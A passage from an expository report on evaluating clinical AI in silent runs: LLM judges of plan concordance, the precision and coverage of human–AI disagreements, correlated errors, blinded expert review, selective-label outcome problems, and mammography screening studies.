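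When plans run to several paragraphs, a team can ask a separate language model whether the AI's plan and the human's amount to the same advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (2025). They took 40 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, had GPT-4.1 write its own answers, and asked three physicians whether each answer agreed with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 of the 40 agreed. Of the models tested as judges, DeepSeek R1 matched that vote best, with a kappa of 0.75, though with so few cases the true value could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.90. All three physicians gave the same verdict in only 61.3% of cases, so their majority vote is itself an uncertain standard.

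A more elaborate method did worse, with a kappa of 0.40. It split each AI answer into about 25 claims and counted the answer as equivalent to the specialist's if the specialist's text supported at least 80% of them. Nearly half of the claims were about points the specialists had not addressed, and the physicians said that one or two points, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict. A judge might therefore do better if it compared only the main decision in each plan.

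Most other evidence concerns judges that grade a single answer, which is a related but different task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, compared agreement with experts in 13 of them and found a range of 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Only eight of the 134 evaluated treatment. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) found that, on patient-management cases, the best of the leading models agreed with physicians 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time. Newer models may do better. Training a smaller model on a few physician-scored cases improved its judgements, but putting such examples into the prompt did not reliably help.

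A judge's very high agreement with a human needs the same scrutiny as any other raw agreement rate. Ferber and colleagues had a physician and a language model check whether a simulated patient gave consistent answers to reworded questions, and the two agreed on 99.5% of 622 pairs. But the physician had found 99.4% of the pairs consistent, so a judge that always answered "consistent" would have agreed with the physician almost as often.

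Judges can also respond to irrelevant features. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, asked six models which of two German discharge summaries was better. Depending on the model, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 17% to 34% of the verdicts, and all six tended to prefer text written by a model. A team that uses a judge should therefore run it with the plans in both orders and hide which plan came from the AI. Rewriting both plans in the same short format would help hide their source. The judge should also come from a different model family than the AI, because a closely related model may share its blind spots.

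Calling different plans equivalent is the judge's more serious mistake, because the case never reaches a reviewer, whereas calling equivalent plans different only takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such leniency. On 50 test items, all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians about whether an AI's answer showed appropriate uncertainty. People should review cases where the judge's verdict is uncertain, along with a random sample of its "equivalent" verdicts. If they find 5 real differences in a sample of 100, and the judge has cleared 2,000 cases, about 100 disagreements are missing from the reviewers' queue.

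## What a disagreement implies when errors are rare

Once the organisers have chosen a rule, every case in a silent run falls into one of the six states described earlier. The number of cases in each state determines how much reviewers can learn from the disagreements. When errors are rare, each disagreement is less likely to reveal one, so disagreements become less useful for finding AI errors as the AI gets better.

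### Precision and coverage

Let E be the number of acceptable differences, A the number of AI-only errors, H the number of human-only errors, and D the number of shared errors of different kinds. These four states make up the disagreements:

disagreements = E + A + H + D

Shared errors of the same kind (S) are missing from the sum because the two actions match.

The AI was wrong in A + D of the disagreements, and in A + D + S cases altogether. So for a team looking for AI errors:

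precision = (A + D) / (E + A + H + D)

coverage = (A + D) / (A + D + S)

A team auditing the humans counts H where the other team counts A:

precision = (H + D) / (E + A + H + D)

coverage = (H + D) / (H + D + S)

D appears in both pairs of formulas because each of these cases contains a mistake by the AI and a mistake by the human.

Reviewers can calculate precision, the share of disagreements that reveal real errors, from the disagreements they have judged. Coverage, the share of all errors that disagreements reveal, also depends on how many errors occur where the AI and the human agree. Reviewers never see these cases, so estimating coverage requires auditing agreements. High precision doesn't imply high coverage, since a team could find a real error in every disagreement it opens and still miss most of the errors in the run.

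### Ten thousand invented cases

Suppose a hospital runs an AI silently on 10,000 prescriptions and, unlike any real hospital, knows the right answer to every one. In 300 cases, the AI is wrong and the doctor is right. The supplier later improves the AI so that it gets 240 of those cases right, and the AI and the doctor now agree on the right answer in them.

| | First AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
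| Same action, and right | 8,000 | 8,240 |
| Acceptable differences (E) | 700 | 700 |
| AI-only errors (A) | 300 | 60 |
| Human-only errors (H) | 800 | 800 |
| Shared errors of the same kind (S) | 100 | 100 |
| Shared errors of different kinds (D) | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 1,900 | 1,660 |
| All AI errors | 500 | 260 |
| Precision for AI errors | 21% | 10% |
| Coverage of AI errors | 80% | 62% |
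| Precision for human errors | 47% | 54% |
| Coverage of human errors | 90% | 90% |

With the first AI, 400 of the 1,900 disagreements contain an AI error, so a reviewer has to open about five to find one, compared with about 20 cases picked at random. The doctors made twice as many errors as the AI, and the same disagreements contain 900 of their 1,000 errors. Even if a hospital set up this run to test the AI, it would work better for auditing the doctors.

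The improved AI makes about half as many errors, but disagreements fall by only 13%, because most disagreements never came from AI errors. A manager who watched only the disagreement rate would see it fall from 19% to 16.6% and could easily conclude that little had changed. Reviewers now have to open about ten disagreements to find one AI error, still far fewer than the roughly 38 cases they would have to open at random. But 100 of the 260 remaining AI errors produce no disagreement, compared with 100 of 500 before.

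### What changes as the AI improves

The fall in precision is hard to avoid because a better AI makes fewer errors, while the acceptable differences and human errors remain. Each disagreement is therefore more likely to reflect a human error. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives an early example from data labelling. When language models and crowd workers disagreed about the quality of a text summary, the experts' rating was usually closer to the models'. On a second set of texts, the models were right more often when they were more confident. Crowd workers are easier to outperform than specialists, so a hospital's first silent run is unlikely to show the same balance.

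Coverage falls only if the improvement leaves the shared errors in place, as it did in the table. Suppose instead that the supplier had removed 80% of every kind of AI error. The AI-only errors would still drop to 60, but each type of shared error would drop to 20. The other 160 shared errors would become human-only errors, because the doctor would still be wrong. The run would produce 1,740 disagreements. Precision for AI errors would fall even further, to about 5%, but coverage would stay at 80%.

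So coverage depends on how strongly the doctors' errors correlate with the AI's. If the errors were independent, the doctors would be wrong in 10% of the cases the AI got wrong, which is their usual error rate. At least 90% of the AI's errors would then show up as disagreements, however accurate the AI became. In the invented hospital, chance alone would give 50 shared errors with the first AI (5% × 10% of 10,000) and 26 with the improved AI, but there are 200 with each.

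### Why humans and AIs make the same mistakes

The human and the AI may both lack the same fact. If an unconscious patient's penicillin allergy is not in the chart, the doctor and the AI may both choose penicillin, and a more capable model would do no better.

Breast screening produces many cases like this. Interval cancers are diagnosed between two screenings, after radiologists have found nothing wrong or further tests have come back clear. Some are invisible on the earlier image, or had not yet started to grow. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running an AI on images from Norway's screening programme. When set to flag the most suspicious 3% of examinations, the AI flagged 81.5% of the cancers that the programme had found at screening, but only 19.0% of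 the 1,812 interval cancers. When set to flag 10%, it flagged 38.2% of the interval cancers. A more sensitive setting therefore finds some of the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed, but it also flags many more healthy women.

Forecasting is a more extreme case, because nobody has seen the outcome yet. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both say 50% will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens. For predictions of the results of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

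Differences in difficulty between cases are enough to produce shared errors. Suppose a doctor and an AI each get 1% of 9,000 easy cases wrong and 30% of 1,000 hard ones, and neither influences the other. Each makes 390 errors. If those errors fell at random across all 10,000 cases, both would be wrong on about 15 cases. Because the errors are concentrated in the hard cases, both are wrong on about 91, nearly all of them hard.

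The same effect appeared in a 1986 software experiment described in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

People and AI models find many of the same cases hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports results on 160 questions about the best explanation for some facts. People correctly answered 82.5% of the questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing.

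The Australian study *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on breast cancers, including some that two radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening. The models missed 17% and 20% of these overlooked cancers, compared with 10% and 13% of those that the screening programme had caught on time. The overlooked cancers were harder for the models too, but both still found most of them.

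Training on human decisions can also pass on human mistakes, such as a habit of prescribing a drug too often. Amoei and colleagues suggest that language models may learn doctors' misleading rules of thumb from medical text. This is plausible, but models trained on human records do not always share many errors with humans. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares two models trained on such records with a majority vote of 48 experts, on 89 research pitches in management. The pair of models was wrong about 33 pitches, and the experts were wrong about 20 of those, compared with 19 expected by chance.

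A silent run also removes copying as a cause of agreement. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. People copy too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked crowd workers questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model had also answered. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the workers were right 36.7% of the time on their own, but only 20.6% when they could see a list of answers Sonnet had suggested.

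Telling an AI to think differently from people does not reliably reduce the overlap in their errors. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts of this kind, and only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative. That prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, and it also made the model's predictions less accurate. In a silent run, such a prompt could replace some shared errors with errors that only the AI makes. These would be easier to find, but they would matter less if the AI would never use that prompt in practice.

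### The Danish screening study

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI on 249,402 screenings from ordinary practice in southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. Two radiologists had originally read each screening independently, and a third had settled their differences. The study compared the AI with the first reader. It was retrospective, but the first reader had never seen the AI's output, so the two judgements were as independent as in a silent run.

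The team set the AI's cut-off so that it would find the same share of cancers as the first readers. Of 2,033 cancers, the AI found 1,292 and the first readers 1,291, but the two sets differed. The AI found fewer of the cancers that the programme had detected at screening (1,166 to the first readers' 1,252) and more of the interval cancers (126 to 39).

The AI and the first readers differed on 23% of the cancers. Since they found almost the same number in total, each must have found about 234 that the other missed. The AI missed 741 cancers, so about 507 were missed by both. Only about 32% of the AI's misses would therefore have shown up as disagreements, far below the 80% coverage in the invented hospital. Coverage of the first readers' misses was about the same. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to the readers', they would have shared only about 270 misses.

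The comparison favours the radiologists in one respect, because the women they recalled had further tests that could reveal a cancer. Women flagged only by the AI had no such tests, so some of its correct warnings may have counted as false alarms. When the team also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the AI detected 35.9% of all cancers and the first readers 31.5%, although some of the cancers found later may not have existed when the women had their mammograms.

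Precision would also have been poor, because fewer than 1% of the screenings involved a cancer. Judging by the positive predictive values, the AI flagged roughly 6,100 women who had no cancer diagnosis, and the first readers flagged about 5,600. Even if half of those alarms had coincided, there would have been about 6,400 disagreements, and fewer than 4% of them would have been cancers that only the AI missed.

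### How much overlap other studies find

Other studies allow a similar calculation, though few used routine cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five language models 2,133 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed. The models were of GPT-4's generation, and newer ones would miss fewer diagnoses.

Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI's plan was dangerous, and took the most common of three crowd workers' answers to each. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also used crowd workers and compared them with GPT-5-mini on tasks that included answering expert-level questions and spotting deception.

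*What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) describes an American study of 3,183 three-dimensional mammograms. The AI and the radiologists each raised a false alarm on about 10% of the examinations.

The last column of the table below shows the humans' error rate on all cases. If the humans' errors had been unrelated to the AI's, the humans would also have made that share of the AI's errors.

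| Study | Error counted | AI errors that the humans also made | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühl and colleagues | Missed cancer | 68% | 36% |
| Zöller and colleagues | Right diagnosis not listed | 62–70% | 49% |
| Shi and colleagues | Wrong answer | 63% | 38% |
| Xu and colleagues | Wrong answer | 71% | 50% |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste* | Wrong verdict on a pitch | 61% | 58% |
| Hall | False alarm | about 23% | 10% |

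The overlap is above chance in every row, though barely for the research pitches. The percentages for missed cancers and wrong answers are high partly because the humans were often wrong. The Danish rates cover only women who had cancer, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks that humans and AI both found difficult. In routine work, where people make fewer mistakes, they would probably share a smaller fraction of the AI's errors.

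Some of these shared errors would still show up as disagreements. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians and models were less likely than usual to put the same diagnosis first when both were wrong, so many of their shared errors would have been visible. In Hall's account, both sides raised a false alarm on 71 mammograms, but they had at least one finding in common on only 46 of them. Comparing only the decision to recall the woman would hide all 71 errors, while comparing the findings would reveal the other 25. Comparing findings would not reveal the shared misses in the Danish study, because both sides recorded those mammograms as normal.

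A person is still a better comparator than a second AI, at least on the tasks that Shi and colleagues used, because a person's errors overlap less with the first AI's. They measured this overlap with a coefficient that is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when both sides always err together. It was 0.41 between people and AI models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

The AI errors that appear as disagreements may not be typical of all its errors, because they are the ones that people avoid. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had differed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the humans missed. A team that saw only these disagreements might conclude that the AI's main weakness was small tumours,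 but it would learn nothing about the cancers that both the AI and the humans had missed.

### Whether the overlap grows as AI improves

Several papers find that AI models' mistakes become more alike as the models get better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend, and harder questions do not seem to explain it. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper about markets for expert services, draws on such results when it assumes that progress removes a model's idiosyncratic errors faster than those it shares with other models. But all this evidence comes from comparing AIs with each other, and AIs could become more alike without becoming more like people.

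There is less evidence about people. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares the wrong rules that people and reasoning models infer when solving puzzles. More capable models more often chose a rule that fitted only part of the evidence. The most common type of error was the same for people and models, and it made up a larger share of the more capable models' errors. Some differences remained, such as unnecessary arithmetic, which appeared in 10% to 16% of the models' errors but only about 5% of people's. But two solvers can make the same type of mistake on different puzzles, and those mistakes would still show up as disagreements.

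As an AI improves, a growing share of its remaining errors may be ones that humans also make. This is plausible but not yet well tested. The strongest argument for it is that some shared errors come from missing information, which a better model cannot supply. A hospital could test it by running successive versions of an AI on the same cases and counting how many of each version's errors its clinicians also made.

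Amoei and colleagues propose a count of this kind before a hospital adopts a language model, and again after any major update. The hospital would adjudicate every case in a sample, including those where the clinician and the model agree, and compare the number of shared errors with the number expected by chance. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. Both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases by chance, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

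They suggest rejecting a model if the ratio is above, for example, 1.2. It takes a very large sample to show that the ratio is below that limit. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000. In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues knew of no published count of this kind from a hospital's own cases. A hospital without such a count should assume that its doctors and its AI share more errors than chance would predict.

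## Judging who was right

Calculating precision and coverage requires knowing which action was right in each case. Experts can review the case, or the organisers can look at what happened afterwards. Expert review is open to several kinds of bias, and outcomes usually show only how the human's choice turned out.

### Running a blinded review

Suppose again that a doctor prescribed penicillin for suspected meningitis and the AI proposed ampicillin. The reviewer should read the case as it stood when the doctor prescribed, and write down what they would have done. They should do this before seeing either prescription, because people tend to move towards an answer they have been shown.

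The file should leave out what happened to the patient. People who know that a patient died tend to overestimate how foreseeable the death was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias would count mainly against the doctor, because the AI's proposal was never carried out.

The reviewer then sees the two prescriptions, labelled only A and B, because some reviewers would otherwise side with a colleague and others might trust the machine too much. As with a language model acting as judge, reviewers should see both actions in the same short format and in random order. Otherwise, longer text could reveal which action was the AI's, and a habit of preferring the first option could look like a preference for the AI. To check the blinding, reviewers can be asked to guess which action was the AI's. If they are right much more than half the time, they can still tell which is which.

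Reviewers should rate each action separately instead of picking a winner, and they should be allowed to answer "both acceptable". The 100 disagreements in the earlier example included 20 AI errors, 10 human errors and 70 acceptable differences. Reviewers who had to pick a winner might split those 70 evenly, and the hospital would then count 55 AI errors and 45 human errors.

Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" verdict for cases where the file lacks an important fact. Liu and colleagues found several studies in which tumour boards overruled an AI's guideline-based advice for good reasons that nobody had given the AI, such as a patient's earlier side effects or wishes. A reviewer with the same incomplete file would tend to side with the AI. After the reviewer commits to a verdict, the organisers can disclose what else the doctor knew and ask again. If the verdict changes, the disagreement came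 from a missing input.

Reviewers who know that every case is a disagreement will expect to find a mistake, and this can influence their answers. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, designed a second-reading step for an AI that interprets chest X-rays in Vietnamese hospitals. They would ask the second reader only whether the patient has a particular condition, without revealing the AI's or the first radiologist's answer. They also expect this to keep readers alert, since the answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, but they did not test whether it does. For treatments, the equivalent is to show one prescription at a time, ask whether it is acceptable, and mix in some cases where the doctor and the AI agreed.

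A second reviewer is most valuable when real errors are rare. In the invented hospital with the improved AI, 160 of the 1,660 disagreements contained an AI error. Suppose a reviewer spots 90% of real errors but also wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable actions. Alone, this reviewer would list 144 real AI errors and 75 false ones, so about a third of the list would be wrong. If two such reviewers judged every case and a third decided the cases where they differed, the list would contain about 156 real errors and 11 false ones.

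That calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. A junior doctor may defer to a senior one, so the reviewers should work separately, and the third should not see the first two verdicts. Reviewers who trained in the same department may also share its habits, so at least one should have trained elsewhere.

### When the reviewers disagree

A tie-break gives every case a verdict, but the verdict can be arbitrary. For example, the eight MYCIN specialists split four to four on penicillin alone as a treatment for one patient. Two of them drawn at random would have disagreed 57% of the time, and a third would have been equally likely to side with either one.

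The organisers should therefore keep every reviewer's verdict as well as the final one, and find out why the reviewers disagreed. Sometimes one of them missed a line in the chart, and pointing it out resolves the disagreement. If they apply different standards, for instance about how much unnecessary antibiotic use is acceptable, the organisers need to write a rule and apply it to all the cases, because the difference in standards may also have affected verdicts on which the reviewers agreed.

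Reviewers will still disagree on some cases because competent specialists differ. An action that many specialists would choose is better classed as an acceptable difference than as an error. It also helps to publish two totals, one for errors that a majority of reviewers found and one for errors that all of them found. If the totals are 40 and 22, readers can see how much the error count depends on the choice of reviewers.

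This problem can be serious enough to rule out expert judgement as a standard. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a study of how language models decide insurance claims. The researchers concluded that they could not produce a credible list of correct answers, partly because the list would depend on which experts they asked.

The same caution applies to the human decisions being compared. In the Vietnamese data, Sanchez and colleagues found an average disagreement rate of 6.5% between the AI and the final report, but one radiologist had labelled more than 99% of the X-rays, so the rate is weak evidence about radiologists in general. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* is a set of consensus recommendations under which anyone who publishes health data should state who assigned the labels and how, and point out labels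 that depended on individual discretion.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Judging by outcomes seems to avoid these arguments. If the patient had a heart attack, the doctor who sent her home was wrong, whatever a panel thinks. But the human's action often determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with nausea. The doctor suspects acid reflux and sends her home, but the AI would have tested her for a blocked coronary artery. Nobody ordered the test, so there is no result to show whether the AI was right. If the doctor had ordered the test and the AI had not proposed it, the result would have helped show who was right. This is called the *selective labels problem*. The human's decision determines which cases have a known outcome, so those cases are not a fair sample of the rest.

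D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. If the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to judge by.

| Officer's decision | AI's proposal | Applications | Known outcome |
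|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 500 | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | 70 repaid, 30 defaulted |
| Refuse | Approve | 60 | None |
| Refuse | Refuse | 340 | None |

An error here means approving someone who would default or refusing someone who would repay. The 840 cases where the officers and the AI agreed don't affect the comparison, because both made the same errors. In the second row, the AI made 70 errors and the officers made 30, a difference of 40. In the third row, the AI's errors could range from none, if all 60 applicants would have repaid, to 60, if all would have defaulted, and the officers were wrong wherever the AI was right. Overall, the AI made somewhere between 20 fewer errors than the officers and 100 more, so we can't tell from the records which was better without further assumptions.

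That range is 120 errors wide, twice the number of loans that only the AI would have approved. An AI that mostly proposes doing less than the humans is therefore much easier to judge by outcomes than one that proposes doing more.

Narrowing the range to a single figure takes strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the case in which a decision-maker, such as a judge, sees more than the record contains. An exact answer then requires assuming that, among people with identical records, the judge's decision was unrelated to how they would have behaved. That assumption fails if the judge notices that a defendant seems agitated in court and reacts to it.

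The organisers also cannot assume that the AI is as accurate on other cases as it is on those with known outcomes. Joshi and colleagues make this point about AI that detects heart disease from an ECG. Only patients who had an echocardiogram have a confirmed diagnosis. The disease is not equally common among other patients, so the share of the AI's warnings that are correct could be quite different among them.

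### Comparing strict and lenient judges

In the United States, a judge often decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only defendants who go home can miss their court date or commit another crime in the meantime, so outcomes are missing for everyone in jail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

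Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants, assigned roughly at random. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 60 miss court. An analyst has the AI rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk, then removes the riskiest 200. If 45 of the remaining 700 missed court, the AI's selection did better than the strict judge's at the same release rate. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 700.

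The comparison assumes that the two judges received similar defendants. It also somewhat favours the AI, because the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons that were not in the record. Contraction therefore tests the AI as an extra filter on a lenient judge's decisions, and can't show what would happen if the AI released people whom even that judge would jail. D'Amour describes a newer method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, that gives tighter bounds on an AI's performance by combining results from both arms of a randomised trial instead of relying on the most lenient decision-maker.

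Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied similar reasoning to bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In one of their simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises this line of work more cautiously, as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

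Judges may care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or about treating racial groups fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both, and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. But they could only check goals that the data recorded. A judge who releases a mother so that her children are not left alone may have estimated the risk correctly and decided to accept it. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, a Courthouse News report on a later study of New York City judges, gives the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. In many disagreements, then, the judge may not have made such a mistake.

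Liu and colleagues describe a study of gynaecological cancers in which an AI consistently proposed more aggressive treatment than the tumour board, which more often took quality of life into account. A hospital that judged both by survival alone could mistake a patient's preference for an error by the board.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explores another way to fill in missing outcomes, which is to trust experts when they are consistent. If several decision-makers all tend to turn down a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes that those cases would have ended badly. This may be reasonable for training an AI, but it is a poor choice for auditing people, because it assumes that they never all make the same mistake.

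### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) found a way to learn something about tests that doctors never ordered. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of these visits. A model predicted which tests would lead to treatment, such as a stent to reopen the artery, using only information available when each patient arrived.

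They used the model only to find groups of patients the doctors might be making mistakes about, and then looked at what had happened to those groups. They did not assume the model was right when it differed from the doctors.

Needless tests could be identified from the recorded results. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of about $90,000 per year of life gained, which is below $150,000, a common limit for what is worth paying, but 62% of the tests exceeded that limit.

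Missed tests were harder to assess. Doctors had tested only 38% of patients even in the highest-risk fifth. The model's predictions implied that testing the other high-risk patients would have produced about 2,700 positive results, while the tests actually done on the same sample of patients had produced 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible, and showed that the doctors had information that the model lacked. Adding ECGs to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients who had a usable one. An overseer who counted every such disagreement as a doctor's error would therefore have greatly overestimated the number of errors.

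So they looked at who had died or had serious heart trouble within 30 days. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, below the 2% at which guidelines suggest considering a test. In the highest-risk of ten groups, it was 15.6%. That group held only 0.15% of the untested patients, but the next-highest group was five times as large and had a rate of 6.8%.

Many doctors seem to have overlooked the risk, rather than recognising it and deciding that these patients were too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients whose records gave such a reason for not treating them. They then looked only at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter of this group, 4.3% still had a serious event.

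The best evidence that more testing would have helped came from differences between shifts. Some triage teams sent more patients for tests than others, and which team a patient met depended largely on when they arrived. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least. Across all patients, death rates did not differ significantly. This comparison assumes that the shifts received similar patients and differed in nothing else that affects survival. The teams that tested more might also have saved lives in other ways, but then lower-risk patients should have benefited too.

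The method has two limits that matter for a silent run. First, it can judge decisions only across a group of patients, not for each individual. Even in the highest-risk group, about five in six untested patients had no serious event within 30 days, and nobody can say which of the remaining patients a test would have saved. Second, it needs a lot of data. Even with nearly a quarter of a million visits, the estimate of missed tests ranged from 16% to almost 100% of the number the doctors had done. A one-month silent run with 64 cases could not support this kind of analysis.

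### Choosing between experts and outcomes

Expert review is the better standard when the overseer wants to know whether a decision was reasonable given what was known at the time. Outcomes depend partly on luck, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* points out, so a good decision can end badly, and a patient given the wrong antibiotic may recover because she had a virus. Review is also the only practical choice when there are few cases, or when someone needs a verdict on a particular one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail to explain that no one can tell from data alone what would have happened to one person under a different decision.

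Outcomes are a better test of who was right than expert review when the reviewers are likely to share the mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain and considered too few other facts. The model that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. A panel of emergency doctors would probably have approved of sending home a high-risk patient who had no chest pain, so an audit that relied on the panel would have missed the error.

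To be useful, an outcome must be recorded whichever action the human took, and soon enough to link it to the decision. Deaths within 30 days meet both conditions, but the result of an optional test is recorded only if someone orders the test. The outcome must also measure what the overseer cares about. For example, the amount spent on a patient's care is a poor measure of how much care the patient needed, because some people have trouble getting treatment.

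For some decisions, neither standard works. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support. Counting all of these patients as hopeless would mostly teach a model when doctors give up. Instead, the researchers used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. Disagreement among those experts did not necessarily mean that one of them was mistaken, since the answer may be impossible to know.

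The two standards also conflicted. Models that did about equally well on patients with known outcomes could give very different estimates for patients whose outcomes were unknown. When Shen and colleagues trained their own model to follow the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes.

In a silent run, the organisers should leave cases like these under "cannot tell" and report precision as a range. If 100 disagreements include 20 confirmed AI errors and 15 cases that nobody can settle, precision for AI errors is between 20% and 35%.

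## What reviewed disagreements have shown in medicine

Several medical studies have reviewed disagreements between an AI and clinicians and reported which side was wrong. Some found mostly human errors, and others found mostly AI errors. Only some of the studies hid the AI's output from the clinicians, and the others may have missed errors that clinicians corrected after seeing it.

### Breast cancer screening

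The largest of these studies, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

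An AI scored every examination, but radiologists saw its alerts only if they used a particular viewing program, and they chose case by case whether to use it. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the program, and the control group was the other 201,079.

The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious. Radiologists first read these mammograms without an alert. If they found nothing suspicious, the program displayed an alert and marked the area of concern. There were 2,233 such disagreements. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

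So at least 9% of these disagreements revealed a cancer that a radiologist had overlooked. The true share may be higher, because radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts and some of those women may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues expected to learn more from two to three years of follow-up. But the programme might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alerts, if the other radiologist had found the mammogram suspicious. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm.

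The AI also tagged 154,891 examinations in this group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to the consensus conference anyway, and 20 of these women had cancer. A reviewer would have to open about 400 of these disagreements to find one cancer that the AI had missed, compared with about 11 alerts to find one that a radiologist had missed. But the 8,032 cases also included many false alarms by radiologists. The conference recalled 1,905 of the women, and further tests found no cancer in 1,885 of them.

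| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 3,140 |
| Radiologist found nothing suspicious and saw an alert | 2,233 | No alerts |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | No alerts |
| Cancer diagnosed after an accepted alert | 204 | No alerts |
| AI tagged the examination normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
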